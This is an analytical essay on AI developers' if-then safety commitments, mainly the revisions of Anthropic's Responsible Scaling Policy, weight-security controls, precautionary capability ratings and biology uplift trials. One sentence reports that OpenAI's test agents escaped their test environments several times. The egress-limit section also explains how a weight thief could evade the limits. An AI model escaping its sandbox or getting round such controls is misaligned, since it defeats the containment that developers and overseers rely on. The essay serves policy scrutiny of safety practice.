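A promise of this kind is called an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gave the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if it needs time to add them. His example was a model whose coaching could give someone with a college education but no deep expertise a better than 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer could keep such a model only if it could store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

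Karnofsky had developed the idea in 2023 with METR, then called ARC Evals. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), monitoring and usage restrictions can wait until a developer deploys a dangerous model, but weight security has to be strong before the developer builds it. If the developer discovers only after building the model that its security is inadequate, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more such models until its security is adequate.

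Making protections conditional on what models can do lets people cooperate even if they disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Those who expect dangerous models next year expect the protections to start then, while skeptics expect to pay for little more than some testing.

Setting a threshold early should also make it harder to relax later. A company that sets one years ahead doesn't yet know which product it will delay. Once the model is finished and customers are waiting, everyone involved has a reason to judge the danger smaller than it first looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, relies on a weaker mechanism than a binding promise. A company would be embarrassed to miss a standard that it has publicly linked to safety.

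If a launch has to wait for security, the whole company has a reason to finish the security work. Anthropic (2026) reports that its policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, though its main example is the classifiers that block misuse. Karnofsky is less sure about the effect on security. He thinks the policy sped up hiring and focused effort on the weights, especially on egress limits, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements to its general security. Both accounts come from people who helped run the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Karnofsky's doubts still deserve some weight because he helped design the idea.

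### From a list of controls to a required outcome

Anthropic (2023) modeled version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for harmless systems such as chess programs, and ASL-2 was for Claude 2 and its contemporaries. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. This included models that gained these abilities only through extra work costing less than 1% as much as their training. Refusal training did not affect a model's classification because it is so cheap to remove.

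Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before training an ASL-3 model, to pause training if its security fell behind what its models required, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid reaching ASL-3 by accident, it would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still reach only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

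The security standard in version 1.0 was largely a list of measures. Staff would reach weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and sensitive steps would need more than one person. Anthropic would also limit queries per set of credentials, set traps for intruders and maintain a team to attack its own systems. These measures were meant to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive.

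Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, replaced its list of security controls with a requirement to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. Anthropic wanted to be able to change its methods as it learned more. There is a good argument for this, since a company can install every control on a list and still be easy to steal from. But an outsider with access could check whether a listed control exists much more easily than whether a company is highly protected.

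Anthropic loosened its testing rules in the same way. It replaced the specified tests with a reasoned case that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often to fix in advance. It dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluation could not yet support it. It also extended the time allowed between evaluations of improvements made after training from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favored frequency over quality.

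Some of these changes followed failures to meet the old rules. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had used tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk minimal in each case, and a three-day delay hardly matters, but it responded partly by relaxing the rules it had failed to meet.

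Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold in two. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and specify the protections for each threshold before training a model that reached it.

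Anthropic also widened the conditions for lowering its safeguards. In 2023 it expected to loosen them substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward global catastrophe, and it refused to use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Under version 2.2, it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government for regulation.

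Anthropic has therefore loosened its promise, though through numbered revisions with a public record of changes. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company gave many people the impression that it was more binding. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalls that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees described it as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

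### How Anthropic decided under version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before the company first activated ASL-3 protections. It only narrowed which insiders the security standard covers. The rest of the procedure dates from the two earlier versions and depends on four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Weight security |
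|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of moderately resourced state programs | ASL-4 expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
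| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4, meant to stop state-level thieves |

For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. A model crosses the AI R&D-5 threshold if two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate would fit into one. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, multiplying 4.2 for growth in leading models' computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. Two years at that rate is an increase of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic set no threshold for hacking but promised to keep assessing it.

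Anthropic starts with a simple check of whether a model needs a comprehensive assessment. It carries one out only if the model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed, if six months of improvements after training have accumulated, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asks for one.

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic identifies who might use the model to cause a catastrophe and how, and has to argue convincingly that it hasn't missed a major route. It then tests versions of the model without refusal training for the skills those routes require. Researchers try to match the best performance a realistic attacker could get, and forecast how far further training and better techniques will raise the scores before the next assessment. Anthropic aims to finish the assessment, including the decision, within about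 a month.

To store a model under ordinary security, Anthropic has to show that the model is "sufficiently below" each threshold, meaning that it is unlikely to get there without surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. If Anthropic cannot show this, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold and raises the protection. Anthropic acknowledges that it may therefore apply ASL-3 for a substantial period to models that are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

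A safeguards assessment then determines whether the company's security meets the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic has to identify the attackers, the assets they want and the routes to them, and keep this analysis current. It has to control access, secure its supply of software and hardware, watch for intruders and fund the work. It also needs plans for audits, which it expects to include independent checks and break-in attempts by expert teams. "Highly protected" is not defined by a number, such as a maximum chance of theft per year, so the result depends on whether the written case persuades the people who decide.

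When Anthropic upgrades to ASL-3, it also runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model doesn't need the next level. Much of the case for ASL-3 depends on this assessment. The standard isn't meant to stop states that specifically target the company, because Anthropic reasons that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If the assessment is wrong, such a state could do more harm with the stolen model, and the security wouldn't be designed to stop the theft.

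When a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready, Anthropic can use a quicker measure that gives the same assurance, such as moving the weights to a single-purpose, isolated network. If no such measure is available, it promises to delete the weights. It also promises not to train any model of comparable or greater ability until the standard is in place.

### Theft before the test and after it

A thief can copy a model's weights before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. During the month or so of assessment, a new model may have only ASL-2 security, which Anthropic designed to stop most opportunistic attackers. To address this, Anthropic forecasts capabilities, compares models still in training with ones that already need stronger security, and can limit further training when a model is just short of a threshold. This approach was stronger in 2023, when the sixfold buffer gave a measurable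 margin. Once a developer has upgraded its security to a given level, it can train later models behind the stronger protections. That closes the gap in protection for that level, but the gap reopens as models approach the next one.

Upgrading security later does not protect a copy that has already been stolen, and the thief can improve that copy as better techniques appear. Anthropic leaves some headroom in its tests in case someone steals a model in the following months and improves it, though it calls such effects very difficult to estimate. Defenders of the stepwise approach can reply that a stolen model doesn't benefit from the developer's later training, and that the remedy is to set the trigger earlier rather than give every model maximum security. That reply is fair if the developer can judge how much a weak model might improve, but without a numerical buffer, the developer has little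 basis for deciding how early to set the trigger.

### Years of work, months of warning

Strong security takes a long time to build. In 2023 Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would require new research and "multiple years of advance planning", while a new generation of models could arrive much sooner. Supporters of if-then commitments see this as a reason to make them, because a company that expects a dangerous capability in two years knows what security it has to build by then, and has promised to pause if that security isn't ready. Anthropic also set an early-warning checkpoint for AI research. It aimed to be at or near ASL-3 security by the time a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

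The approach worked at ASL-3, in that Anthropic declared the standard met in May 2025, some 20 months after first promising it, and says it did so at reasonable cost. But by February 2026, Karnofsky writes, the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the ASL-4 thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to build state-proof security in that time without something like a pause, possibly for years. The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 was gone, because the new goals seemed "daunting and abstract". A deadline seems to motivate a company that can picture meeting it. Anthropic rewrote the policy that month, and in version 3 it no longer promised to meet the highest levels alone.

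### The developer as judge

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is far enough below a threshold and whether the security is good enough. They also interpret the policy where it is unintentionally ambiguous. But their company loses money if they decide that a model is too close to a threshold or that the security is inadequate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that this conflict of interest was among Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting the policy. The higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them.

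The burden of proof is the best defense against this, since a company can't avoid an upgrade merely by pointing to a lack of evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, the two officials also share their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company promised to publish summaries of its assessments and to tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2. About once a year, an outside reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. None of these outside parties could overrule a finding that a model was safe to store under weaker security.

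The people who devised if-then commitments did not expect developers to police themselves indefinitely. METR wrote in 2023 that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. Karnofsky, in a Carnegie Endowment paper, called for qualified outside auditors and eventually regulation stricter than companies would choose. In 2024 he thought that in about two years policymakers might be able to write rules based on tested commitments. Under California's SB 53, developers still decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

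## The case for acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Raising security in steps works only if a developer can tell when its model has reached the next step. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not tell whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it put them in place anyway and was open about the uncertainty. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer adds stronger protections because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, without concluding that it has.

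Anthropic had partly planned this. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed below the CBRN-3 threshold for biological and similar weapons but had improved on some weapons-related tests. Anthropic then decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown they were necessary. It wanted them running before a model needed them and expected to have to fix its first attempt.

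### What the biology tests measured

Anthropic uses two kinds of test. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and it requires harder tasks and usually a trial with human participants. Most of the tests for Opus 4 were rule-out tests, so a good score did not show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

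The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, without safeguards. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (1.70 times as high) and the Opus 4 group 63% (2.53 times as high). Every participant still made critical errors.

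Anthropic had decided that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's multiple was in the acceptable range, but the company judged it too close to rule out the threshold. The size of the trial supports that caution, because the reported margin on the Opus 4 score was 13 points, and an average of 76% instead of 63% would have made the multiple 3.0, above the 2.8 limit.

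The upper limit is harder to defend. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%, which no group could reach if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scoring rubric, so outsiders cannot tell whether scores are capped. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without explaining the term.

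Results from the other tests were mixed.

| Test | What Anthropic would have counted as concerning | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 80% rules the threshold in; below 50% rules it out | 0.83 and 0.72 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions with images | Matching the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
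| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |
| Four benchmarks of laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's specialists also questioned Claude over three days. They found substantially higher risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Other outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried.

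These results did not show that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice build a weapon, but Anthropic could not convincingly rule this out. Under its own burden of proof, it therefore had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Anthropic did rule out the next level, CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programs. A bioengineering expert who spent two days looking for such help found Opus 4 about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards.

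Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks. Scores below 0.50 would have ruled the threshold out, and Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation of scores in Sonnet 4's range. Anthropic kept the model under the lower ASL-2 protections because it was well below Opus 4 in the uplift trial and in the judgment of Deloitte's experts. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the virology scores alone did not settle the question, so Anthropic had to weigh the tests against one another.

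### What Anthropic switched on

The security half of ASL-3 consisted of more than 100 new controls against six ways attackers could reach the model weights, from infected laptops to attacks on software suppliers. Most of them follow established practice at security-conscious companies.

An employee who needs access to the weights now has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval on the spot. An attacker who takes over one employee's account still needs someone else to approve the request. Access expires automatically.

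Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which lets work computers run only approved software, so a malicious program that arrives as an email attachment won't start. The company expects this to stop less sophisticated malware. For the code that handles weights and security systems, it added extra reviews and requires programmers to sign their changes cryptographically, which makes it harder to slip in a hidden weakness.

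Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data, called egress limits, the most unusual of its security measures. They rely on the size of model-weight files, which take much longer to transfer than a password or a design document.

Anthropic's public account gives no file sizes or speeds, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, about the speed of an ordinary home connection, copying them takes about 44 hours. A thief who started at six on Friday evening would finish at about two on Sunday afternoon, possibly before anyone came back to work. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would have to stay undetected for about 185 days, while anyone watching the network could notice a steady stream of data going somewhere it shouldn't.

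Compressing the files to a quarter of their size would cut the 185 days to about 46. A thief could also use several ways out at once. The limit must allow legitimate traffic, in which a patient thief can hide, and it does nothing to stop someone from walking out with a storage drive. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

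Even so, an egress limit is the only one of these controls that gives defenders time after the others have failed. It can also slow attackers more capable than those ASL-3 covers.

### Precautionary ratings at other developers

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, and rated it High in biology. OpenAI defines a model as High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledged that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

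*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as a model for other developers. But the safeguards OpenAI described were aimed mainly at users: refusals, systems that flag suspicious requests, and expert review. A critical blog post, *ChatGPT Agent*, noted that OpenAI had not said whether it had implemented the security controls that a High rating also requires. It added that those controls are so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have implemented them. OpenAI's precautionary rating therefore gave the public much less information about weight security than Anthropic's did.

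Google DeepMind makes its tests more cautious by setting an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with CBRN weapons, but it did not find that the model had reached the level itself. An alert gives a developer time to prepare, but it doesn't determine how well the weights need to be protected in the meantime.

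OpenAI's decision on Astra in August 2026 had larger consequences because it involved Critical, the top level of the company's scale. OpenAI paused some work on the model after a few days of internal tests and expert opinion could not rule out hacking ability at that level. Barak wrote that he was proud of the company for "erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026) asked in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* whether the caution had come too late, since OpenAI's test agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks.

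### Why caution is the better mistake

A developer that isn't sure how dangerous a model is may protect it too much or too little. Too much protection wastes money and time, but the developer can correct that later. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if further study showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. Too little protection may lead to the theft of a dangerous model, which nobody can reverse.

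A developer should act on even a small probability of danger if the expected harm is large enough relative to the cost of protection. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *H* the expected harm from leaving a dangerous model under the weaker protections, and *C* the cost of the stronger ones. The stronger protections are worth their cost when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. With hypothetical values of $10 billion for *H* and $100 million for *C*, a developer should act on any probability above 1%. No biology test available in 2025 could have shown that the probability for Opus 4 was 1% or less.

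Weight security also has smaller drawbacks than safeguards against misuse. Filters on a model's answers inconvenience legitimate customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities would also block some work by people defending their own systems. Two-person approval and egress limits burden the developer's staff but not its customers. A developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous therefore has less reason to hold back on protecting the weights than on filtering answers.

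Precautionary activation also helps with timing. Anthropic found that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Without activating the new controls as a precaution, the company would have had to delay Opus 4 until the studies were finished or store and sell it under ASL-2 while they continued. Activation let it release the model and keep studying it, but only because the controls were already built.

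Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight developers' biology tests and concluded that Anthropic's decision was largely justified. They judged that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But in their view the tests made the danger plausible, and the developers could not exclude it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defended the decision on similar grounds. It described an AI-assisted attack as unlikely but potentially very severe, and acknowledged that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

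### What a threshold loses

The drawback of precaution is that it makes the threshold a matter of judgment. Under a strict if-then commitment, a test result triggers the protections. With Opus 4, Anthropic raised its protections although the uplift score, 2.53, was within the 2.8 limit it had called acceptable. That judgment was cautious, but the same discretion would let a company decide, with more money at stake, that a similar score was far enough below the limit.

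Outsiders can do little to check such a judgment while the rubrics and many of the results are secret. Some secrecy is justified because test details could help an attacker. Ho and Berg doubt that this risk explains all of it, since the missing information included whether scores could exceed 100%. They also found that developers rarely run one another's tests. They considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

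"We cannot rule it out" is also a more comfortable statement for a company than "our model can help people make biological weapons". The company gets credit for caution and can still back away later. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, was much blunter in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said that in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models, and he raised the possibility of someone trying to make something like COVID. Governments deciding how seriously to take the danger would benefit more from a plain finding than from a precaution.

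Precautionary ratings also risk becoming routine. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gave the new flagship model the same precautionary High rating and repeated the sentence about lacking definitive evidence almost word for word. Anthropic released an update to Opus 4 the same month, and the *Claude 4.1 System Card* began its biology section with the tests for ruling out ASL-4. Once a developer treats every new leading model as over a threshold, the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones and instead sets the minimum security for a flagship product.

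Acting when danger cannot be ruled out leaves the weights better protected, but it makes the threshold less useful as a signal to others. According to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would serve as clear signals for the whole industry to act together, but found itself in a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Rivals can easily ignore a signal based on one company's doubts about its own model.

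The rule will also be much harder to follow at the next threshold. Meeting the stronger standard at ASL-3 took 5.2% of Anthropic's employees, and the company could release its model on schedule. Where the standard is protection against states, mere doubt about a model could delay development by years.

Ruling out danger is also getting harder, because a test that every new model passes cannot show that any of them is safe. In a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic assessed an unreleased model that it used heavily inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

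### What a clear finding would take

A developer can quickly get a clear answer about whether a model has dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a Critical rating for Astra to confirming it. Astra first scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. The team suspected that it had seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results left little room for dispute, because a working attack on a well-protected system directly demonstrates the dangerous ability.

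Nobody can test biological capabilities the same way, because the equivalent demonstration would mean making a weapon. The nearest safe substitute is a trial in which novices do harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills. In 2024 Anthropic ran such a pilot with eight people and found no benefit from Claude, though all the participants, including those without it, did surprisingly well. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

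Those two organizations funded the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models, including Opus 4, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

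This is weak evidence that Opus 4 was safe. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, too low for a trial of that size to detect even a large effect. By the usual formula for trial sizes, reliably detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every procedure.

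The trial did show how much written tests can mislead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions on computer-based biology tasks correctly, compared with about 5% without it. The gain in the laboratory was uncertain, so a written uplift trial like Anthropic's cannot settle how much AI helps there, although it was more than most developers had. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with a human uplift trial, though Meta had run one for an earlier model, Llama 3.

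A clear finding in biology would therefore need a large laboratory trial, with a rubric open to an independent body and a definition, fixed beforehand, of which results would count as crossing the threshold. Fixing the definition beforehand matters because Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one virology task, above the 80% that Anthropic had set for concluding that the threshold was crossed, and the company said only that its concern had increased. Ho and Berg suggest that developers run laboratory studies at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every release. They warn that even these studies could overstate the danger by supplying equipment that a real attacker would lack, or understate it by giving people too little time.

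Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while Hong and colleagues' participants were still in the laboratory, and the results appeared six months after the last session. The delay matters less if the result is positive, because once a trial shows that one model can help novices build a weapon, developers can assume the same of more capable successors trained on similar data. A negative result no longer applies after the next big improvement, so a developer that wants to keep a new model under weaker protections needs new evidence each time.

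## The case that no developer can promise the highest security alone

In May 2025, Anthropic could adopt its ASL-3 protections without being sure they were needed because it was able to build them by itself. Its next thresholds would have required it to keep state-backed hackers from stealing its weights. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thought the company could not do this in time without something like a pause. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, which kept its existing protections but turned the higher levels of security into recommendations for the whole industry.

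### If one careful developer stops

The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so restraint by one may achieve little. In version 3.0, Anthropic said that if one developer paused to add protections while others kept training and releasing models without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

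The argument applies to weight theft because a thief can choose which developer to steal from. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and one of them pauses for two years to protect its weights against states. A spy agency can still steal from one of the other two, so the pause adds little safety. The pause would help much more if the company were well ahead of its rivals, because the agency could not get an equivalent model by stealing from anyone else.

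When Anthropic announced the new policy, it also cited politics as a reason for the change. It said that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and now put competitiveness and growth first, and that ambiguous test results gave the company a weak case for changing their minds. Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the intent of the policy.

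In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considered whether a pause by Anthropic alone might be worthwhile because rivals might follow or the rest of the world might take alarm. He doubted the first because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He doubted the second because a developer can be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position for more than nine months, and he thought a pause in that position would mostly look like crying wolf. He could imagine pausing to sound the alarm becoming Anthropic's best option, but he did not want the company to commit to it in advance.

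Karnofsky is more pessimistic than Anthropic, which officially calls the situation a collective action problem. In a typical collective action problem, everyone would prefer that all stop rather than none, and credible mutual promises would solve it. Karnofsky does not think the AI race is like that, because some rivals would welcome a chance to overtake. If he is right, voluntary promises to match one another's security will achieve little, and only governments can bring everyone up to the same level.

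### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, appears to be the latest. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The last column gives only the parts of those recommendations that concern weight theft.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Weight security recommended to all |
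|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside applications and software updates |
| Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; brief policymakers on the most worrying routes | Roughly RAND SL4 |
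| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it and give it wide access | Report on abilities, behavior, monitoring and risk | None specified |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Research on extreme security, close monitoring of internal development, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards, risk reports with outside review | Roughly RAND SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

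Under the recommendations, a developer should be able to make a strong case that theft of its weights would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects developers to need the measures in the table to make that case.

Anthropic suggests modest precautions to other developers for known weapons. Its earlier policy associated ASL-2 with opportunistic thieves and required ASL-3 to also stop criminal gangs and corporate spies. Anthropic still maintains ASL-3 security, so it now appears to ask less of other developers than of itself.

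The security level recommended for automated research looks too low for its purpose. A developer should be able to argue that even teams backed by "top-tier states" could not do significantly more harm by stealing the weights, and Anthropic expects this to take security of about SL4. But RAND's SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hackers, while its SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation.

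Anthropic adjusts the requirement to the attackers a developer faces. A developer should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible, industry-wide safety regime, so members of such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. For example, an enforceable agreement between the United States and China could lower the security that developers in both countries need. Without one, a developer would have to plan for the other country's best hackers.

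Anthropic has redefined both thresholds that call for SL4 since February. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model has had to be able to substitute for scarce experts throughout the process, which is a stricter requirement, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

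Version 3.0 defined the automated-research threshold the same way as AI R&D-5 in the old policy. A developer now reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. If the ordinary rate were a ninefold improvement a year in computing power and algorithms combined, doubling it would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement a year. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. In July, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

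Anthropic's policy no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons or hacking, though GovAI notes that hacking was never a formal category. An Anthropic model with the hacking ability that OpenAI confirmed in Astra would not cross any of the four thresholds because of that ability alone.

### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, though it does not guarantee that those protections will work against attackers who keep adapting. GovAI observes that Anthropic no longer says clearly whether it would pause if it could not keep even this commitment.

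Most of the other firm duties concern disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

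Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their criticisms. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review at other times. At least 200 employees must also receive the complete report. These rules make it harder to hide a dangerous decision, but they do not let anyone outside Anthropic stop one.

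### Security goals with public grades

Anthropic sets out its plans for better security in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company reports on whether it meets them. Karnofsky compares the change to a runner getting a better time by aiming for a personal record instead of a world record. He thinks public embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews can drive the work without the threat of a halt to training.

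Anthropic's current Roadmap (2026) contains the remaining goals and a log of changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the original wording of goals the company has completed or dropped. The goals most relevant to security stood as follows on October 19, 2026.

| Goal | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start research projects on extreme security | April 2026 | Completed, with two projects |
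| List what strictly isolated systems would need and estimate the cost | May 2026, later September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights | September 2026 | Completed, and tested on live traffic |
| Centralize records of AI development and use AI to search them for threats | January 2027 | Open |
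| Make most of a long list of ordinary security improvements | July 2027 | Open; Anthropic added data center and platform security in October |

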